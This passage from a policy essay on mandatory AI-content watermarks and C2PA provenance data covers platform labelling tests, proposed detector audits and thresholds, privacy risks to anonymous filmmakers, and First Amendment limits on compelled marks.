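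In the September test, 15 of the 17 files had machine-readable signals, so missing marks explain few of the failures. A public tool could verify the C2PA records in the two files from OpenAI, and Instagram and X labelled both files. TikTok labelled neither, although it says it reads C2PA metadata.

Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts and found that the platforms had stripped most of the original signals, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checkers could detect. This fits the laboratory results, in which image watermarks survived routine processing. TikTok consistently attached new C2PA data recording its own AI labels, so at least one large platform can add such records to its files.

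Consistent labelling is possible. In March, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every OpenAI image and video they received, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026). But YouTube did not label the only OpenAI video in the September test. That single result doesn't establish a trend, but it is a reason to test more than once.

Labels are less common on the posts that matter most. Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched the four platforms for posts on subjects such as floods, war and politics, and examined a sample by hand. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the posts the researchers judged to be deepfakes. The researchers may have misjudged some posts by eye, and some of the deepfakes may never have had a mark for the platform to read.

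AI companies' own detectors are not dependable either. Indicator and WITNESS examined 13 companies for Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* (August 2026). Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the images from the company's own tool, which should be the easiest test.

### Technical requirements, audits and enforcement

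Nemecek and colleagues propose a three-layer system whose first layer sets numerical technical requirements. For sensitive uses such as elections and education, detectors would have to find at least 90% of marks after a specified set of edits, while flagging no more than 1% of unmarked files. For the most critical uses, the thresholds would be 95% and 0.1%. Academic benchmarks already exist for text, images and audio, so the first step would be to combine them.

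In the larger run, the image and video watermarks meet the 90% requirement. The text watermarks fail it, and the audio watermarks fail it after the audio's speed is changed.

The 1% limit is too loose for a platform that checks everything, as the 900,000 false alarms in the example show. It might be acceptable for a journalist who checks one suspicious picture and has other evidence. Automatic public labels should have to meet the 0.1% limit.

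The second layer is independent auditing. An accredited laboratory would test a detector before release, at regular intervals and after any serious failure. It would submit files to the detector and record the results, usually without seeing the company's secret keys. The US government already uses private laboratories in this way to test encryption products, and NIST validates the results.

Regular tests can still mislead if they never change. Nemecek and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars passed the official laboratory test for years before independent testers measured them on the road. An AI provider could similarly tune its watermark to a published set of test pictures. Laboratories should keep some test files secret and check marks on real platforms.

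An audit must also confirm that the version people use is the version that passed. This matters for the text watermarks in Claude and Gemini because, as *Watermarks Without Verification* describes, outsiders cannot inspect their strength, thresholds or keys. Published research on similar watermarks supports Anthropic's claim that its watermark survives light editing, but nobody outside the company had verified this for Claude when the paper appeared in September.

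Enforcement is the third layer. Companies would need a certificate before using a system in a sensitive setting, and regulators could fine those that failed or refused an audit. The company using the system in that setting would pay for the audit, so a volunteer who publishes an open model would not have to. A public register would list the audit results.

The specimen clause for AI marks has penalties and a presumption of compliance, but no performance condition. A group of companies could therefore designate a watermark that disappears whenever someone resizes a picture, and every company that used it would normally be presumed to comply.

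### Would demanding proof delay every standard?

One objection to adding a fourth condition is that section 512(i) already had three and produced no standard in 28 years, and another would give reluctant companies something else to dispute. Nemecek and colleagues admit that their system could slow AI development, particularly for small firms. They think standards bodies could choose provisional benchmarks within a year, but expect enforcement in high-risk areas to take two to four years.

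A standard that had to wait for a perfect watermark would also never be adopted. Fritz sees no clear winner among current methods and expects watermark designers and attackers to keep trying to outdo each other. Katz argues for using provenance data despite its flaws, partly because unmarked files will attract more scrutiny as marks become common.

That argument is weaker while platforms strip so many marks, because genuine photographs will lose their records too and attract the same suspicion. Weak marks can also do harm. Nemecek and colleagues cite research in which warnings on some false news headlines made people more likely to believe those without warnings. Official approval of a weak mark could make this worse.

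Delay would do less harm under the specimen clause than under section 512(i), because the clause's duties do not depend on a standard. Image and video watermarks could also qualify before audio watermarks do. Young and colleagues recommend much the same for policy generally, starting with methods that are ready and raising expectations as the technology improves.

The clause could therefore include a new paragraph 4(d) requiring the measure to have passed independent tests within the past 12 months. For each type of content, NIST would publish limits on how many marks may be lost in ordinary handling and how many unmarked files a detector may flag as marked. The condition would not apply to types of content for which NIST had published no limits, so a delay at the agency could not block a standard.

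The tests would have to treat manifests differently from watermarks. Recompressing a picture breaks its manifest, so C2PA's format would fail if a laboratory compressed the file and looked for a valid record. The laboratory should instead post the picture on a platform that follows the standard and check whether a viewer can still find the record.

Suppose NIST requires an image watermark to survive in at least 90% of edited pictures and its detector to flag no more than 0.1% of unmarked ones. A laboratory finds that one watermark survives in 97% of edited pictures and that its detector flags two of 10,000 genuine photographs (0.02%), so the watermark passes. A year later, platforms have adopted a new compression format and only 70% of the marks survive. The watermark stops being a standard measure, and AI providers that use it lose the presumption. They must still mark their pictures, and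 a provider that keeps the old watermark has to show that it is good enough despite published evidence that it is not.

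## What would a marking standard do to privacy and free expression?

A marking standard could reveal who filmed an abuse, and it could make a letter translated with AI look as suspect as one forged with it. Careful rules about what a mark records would reduce both risks, but they would do less to control how platforms and governments use marks. Section 512(i) is a poor guide because its definition of a standard technical measure (STM) gives users no say and no protection.

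### No seat for users

Limb (A) requires a consensus of copyright owners and service providers, and limb (C) covers only providers' costs. Many people who post videos own copyrights, but their interests can differ from a film studio's. In its 2022 comments to the U.S. Copyright Office, the Niskanen Center, a think tank, asked for the definition to recognise creators who depend on the internet for their audience, such as YouTube video essayists, because they are especially exposed to false infringement claims.

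Other commenters worried most about measures that automatically block uploads or take them down. Software cannot accurately recognise fair use, which is US copyright law's allowance for uses such as criticism and parody, and it may block a copy that someone has licensed. Some also raised privacy concerns. The Office agreed in principle that reforms should not open services to privacy flaws, but none of its three proposed amendments would have protected users or included them in the consensus.

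The specimen clause for AI marks has the same gap. It adds organisations that rely on marks, such as newsrooms, but a newsroom may want to know more about a file than the person who made it can safely reveal. *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (2025), which draws on the human rights group WITNESS's experience as a C2PA member, recommends that standards groups write human rights into their governance, include civil society and assess possible harms thoroughly.

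### The filmmaker's name

WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, published in July 2026, is built on seven hypothetical scenarios. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes one of them at length. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her foreign distributors require it. When she installs it, she enters her name, email address and country. The software then attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the setting to turn this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened.

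Months later she films a confrontation between managers and workers organising without official recognition. She tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad, but her name is attached to it.

The C2PA standard does not require a creator's name. Software that adds one relies on an optional addition to the standard, which Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) describes as a way for people to prove control of a digital identity and document their role in a file. Otherwise, the company that made the software or device signs the manifest, the record of the file's origin. A rule could therefore require marks on AI-generated content without requiring anyone's identity.

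Real software has come close to this scenario. Bray (2024), in *Lane Provenance*, found that Adobe's photo editor Lightroom recorded "Timothy Bray" as the author of a picture and gave him no way to change the name. Bray still wanted better identification, because he decides what to believe online largely by deciding whom to believe. A newsroom with a picture of a flooded street would probably want the same, but the information that makes a picture credible can also endanger the photographer.

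Removing names does not always keep people anonymous. In the extracts on Techdirt, Masnick's technology news site, WITNESS warns that someone could combine harmless details from many files. Suppose 5,000 people in a city own the same model of camera, and a photographer's anonymous pictures record that model and the times of four protests. If the police know who attended each protest, they might find 200 owners at the first, 20 at both the first and second, and only one at all four.

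WITNESS also fears that a government could deliberately use the system against journalists by making them register with a national authority before their work can carry trusted credentials. This would not require any change to C2PA's specification. WITNESS thinks the more likely danger in the near term may be a well-meaning regulator who requires C2PA without understanding this risk. *When AI Transparency Tools Might Endanger Human Rights* (Phillips, 2026) describes another scenario, in which someone's views lead a government to exclude them from a job verifying content.

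The evidence does not support Masnick's stronger claim that identity requirements are "close to inevitable" once marking is compulsory. California requires a mark to include a unique identifier, but not the user's name. If the AI provider keeps a log connecting identifiers to accounts, a court order could still reveal who made a satirical picture of a mayor. The provider could prevent this by deleting the connection or never recording it.

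Checking a file can also reveal information about the viewer. If the viewer's software fetches a manifest from a company's server, the company can learn which picture the viewer was checking and the viewer's IP address. A checker that works entirely on the viewer's device avoids this.

### Redaction and personal data

C2PA lets people redact many of the assertions in a manifest. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) explores ways to hide the signer's identity as well. For example, a photographer of human rights abuses may want to show a connection to a news agency but stay anonymous. The agency does not want to be able to identify the photographer either, because a government might force it to reveal the name.

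The agency's photographers could all sign with the same key. A viewer could then verify the agency without learning which photographer signed. But if one photographer lost the key, a forger could sign pictures as the agency, and the agency would have to replace everyone's key. More advanced cryptography can give each member of a group a separate secret while hiding which member signed.

Redaction has practical limits. The filmmaker in the scenario does not know that there is anything to redact. Even if she removes her name from the clip, an earlier manifest may remain in an online database, and a watermark could lead a viewer back to it. The feature that recovers stripped provenance data could thus undo a redaction she made for her safety.

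California tries to solve the problem by dividing provenance data into two kinds. In AGORA's text of AB 853, "personal provenance data" contains personal information, or unique details of a device or service that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. "System provenance data" describes the type of device or system, or the content's authenticity, and is data that no one could reasonably associate with a particular user. The bill's ban on stripping covers system data and digital signatures. In the image of the flooded street, the image generator's name would be system data, while the user's account name would be personal data.

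This division is sensible, but it has a large exception. AB 853 defines a digital signature as identifying "the user or entity" vouching for the information, but does not count anything inside a signature as personal data. If the filmmaker signed the clip with a certificate in her own name, a large platform could not knowingly strip the signature, and AB 2713 still protects signatures.

The division also works poorly when details from many files are combined. From 2028, California will require new cameras to record their model and the time by default. Those details don't identify anyone from a single picture, but they did across several pictures in the example of the four protests. AB 853 does not specify whether a court should consider one file or a photographer's whole body of work.

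### Translation, editing and suspicion

A second objection is that marking could expose the AI use of people who have nothing else to hide. In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, Masnick (2026) argues that a text watermark shows only whether a writer used AI, not how. A student who had a chatbot write an essay and an immigrant who had one correct the grammar of a job application could get the same result. Masnick worries especially about people writing in a second language and people with disabilities.

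Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems from its marking requirement to the extent that they assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied. Masnick notes on Techdirt that the Code of Practice does not require marks on text that a model has only cleaned up, translated or spellchecked. Anthropic watermarks such text anyway. Masnick accepts that distinguishing between uses could be difficult, and adds that the watermark is less likely to show up in most lightly processed text.

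Some evidence supports Masnick's fear of hostility. In a thread quoted by Gruber (2026), Masnick reports that several people had left the social network Bluesky for X because they were ridiculed when they mentioned using AI. These are anecdotes from one person's acquaintances. Techdirt's *We’re Training Students To Write Worse To Prove They’re Not Robots* describes a student who began using AI because of a tool meant to prevent it.

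Most such cases involve detectors that infer AI use from writing style. According to Meyer, in *The AI watermark will flag the wrong writers*, Stanford researchers tested seven of these detectors in 2023, and the detectors flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers. A watermark detector does not rely on style, so it should not flag people merely for writing simple English. It could therefore be fairer to non-native writers who don't use AI, but not to those who use it for corrections.

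Masnick also claims that people hostile to AI now have a detector they can use to accuse others. This exaggerates the problem for now, because Anthropic and OpenAI open their text detectors only to approved organisations. The problem would grow if a fair-access rule opened them to everyone.

Some writers object to the watermark itself because it affects the choice of words. 404 Media's *Anthropic's Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care At All* rejects the idea that a system can swap synonyms without affecting meaning. The blogger Zvi replies in *This Is Fine* that people cannot tell watermarked text from other AI output. The objection is stronger when a model edits somebody's own prose, because the watermark may favour a synonym the writer would not have chosen.

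A better mark would record how someone used AI. C2PA's format can already distinguish a generated picture from an edited photograph, but a label that reads only "AI" omits that distinction. People would still disagree about which edits matter, as Meta's users did.

### Can the government require a mark?

The US Constitution's First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The Supreme Court has applied tests of different strictness:

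- A law that dictates the content of someone's speech normally faces strict scrutiny. The government must have a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a requirement that professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past gifts had reached charity.
- Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can more easily require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services. The rule must reasonably relate to preventing deception and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. The case concerned lawyers who advertised "no fee" arrangements without mentioning that losing clients might owe court costs.
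- Other regulation of commercial speech usually faces the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980). The rule must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a California notice about state-funded abortions. It reasoned that the notice did not concern the services of the clinics that had to display it, and that abortion was a controversial subject.

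A machine-readable mark from an AI provider has a good chance of falling under *Zauderer* because it is a factual disclosure about how the company's own product made a file, and it takes up no space in the picture. A challenger could respond that the picture is the user's speech, perhaps a political cartoon, and that a forced disclosure about it is not advertising. The challenger could also cite Masnick's point about stigma to argue that the use of AI is controversial. The challenger's first argument seems stronger, because the disclosed fact is not in dispute.

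Courts have been less tolerant of large visible labels. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge in California blocked most of AB 2839, a law on election deepfakes that required labels on manipulated satire. The label's text had to be as large as the largest other text in the video, so it would have filled the screen in Christopher Kohls's parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement. The judge found that a label this large would drown out the message.

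That reasoning does not apply to an invisible watermark, or to a small notice below a post that viewers can open for details. A lawmaker who wants a marking rule to survive a legal challenge should therefore require a machine-readable mark that does not visibly change the picture.

A rule requiring marks to name a work's author would also face the objection that it restricts anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Marks that identify only the AI system largely avoid this problem.

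### Identifying, blocking and demoting

Some commenters on STMs distinguished tools that identify copyrighted works from tools that block them. Once a record company's software finds a song in a video, the company can license the use, share the advertising money, send a takedown notice or do nothing. This lets a person consider fair use before the video is removed, instead of having an automatic filter decide immediately.

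Identification is also the safer choice for AI-generated content. A satirist's picture of a politician can stay online with a note that AI made it. But identification itself puts the filmmaker at risk, even if every platform leaves her clip online. Limiting a standard to identification therefore protects expression better than it protects privacy.

Platforms can also use marks to decide how many people see a post. If a network shows marked files to fewer people, translated videos and videos with synthetic voices for people who cannot speak may lose viewers along with deceptive pictures. Errors also become harder to notice, because an artist can use a caption to correct a wrong label but may never learn that a detector's mistake caused the platform to rank a painting lower in the feed.

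Demoting unmarked files would affect far more people. *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* (Castellanos and Santos, 2026) points out that most content still has no provenance data. Suppose a platform receives 100 million pictures a day, of which 10 million are AI-made and marked and 5 million are photographs with C2PA records. Demoting the rest would penalise 85 million pictures, including those from people with older phones and from photographers who removed their records for safety.

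C2PA has recognised this kind of pressure. Its *Initial Adoption Assessment* lists harm to people who cannot consistently use the tools for privacy reasons, and WITNESS's *Harms Modelling in the C2PA* gives algorithmic ranking as an example of what might force people to participate. A freelance journalist whose unmarked work reached nobody would feel pressure to use the system even if it were officially voluntary.

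The law has limited power over how platforms rank marked files. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to show in a curated feed. A law that ordered platforms to demote marked files would therefore burden both users and platforms, and a law that forbade demotion would also face a challenge. It would be safer for Congress to ensure that a marking standard neither requires nor forbids demotion.

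### A condition to protect users

As written, the specimen clause could make the filmmaker's position worse. Paragraph 2 requires platforms to keep any mark in a published format available to viewers, which would include a manifest containing her name. During the EU's drafting process, WITNESS (2026) asked for a rule that marks should not contain personally identifiable information by default. The following wording applies that idea to the specimen clause and adds protection against the other harms:

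> 4(e). A standard marking measure must not, by default, identify the people who make, edit or view content, whether directly, through a digital signature or by linking their files. It must distinguish content that an AI system generated from content that the system only corrected, translated or made accessible.
>
> 7. A person who adds identifying information to a mark may later remove it from the file and from any record that a company controls. A platform that helps with the removal does not violate paragraph 2.
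>
> 8. A standard marking measure must not require anyone to block content or change its ranking. A platform that labels content as AI-generated must offer a way to challenge the label.

Paragraph 4(a) should also include organisations that represent people who make and share content, so that users have a say before a standard applies to them.

With these changes, the filmmaker's software would leave her name out of the exported clip unless she had chosen to add it. If she had added it for a film festival, she could later have it removed from both the clip and the stored manifest, but not from copies strangers had already saved. The press freedom organisation could sign the published version in its own name, so viewers would know who vouched for it.

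Claude's text watermark would not meet paragraph 4(e), because Anthropic applies it to text that Claude corrected or translated as well as to text that Claude wrote. Before the watermark could become a standard measure, Anthropic would have to leave corrected and translated text unmarked or give it a different signal.
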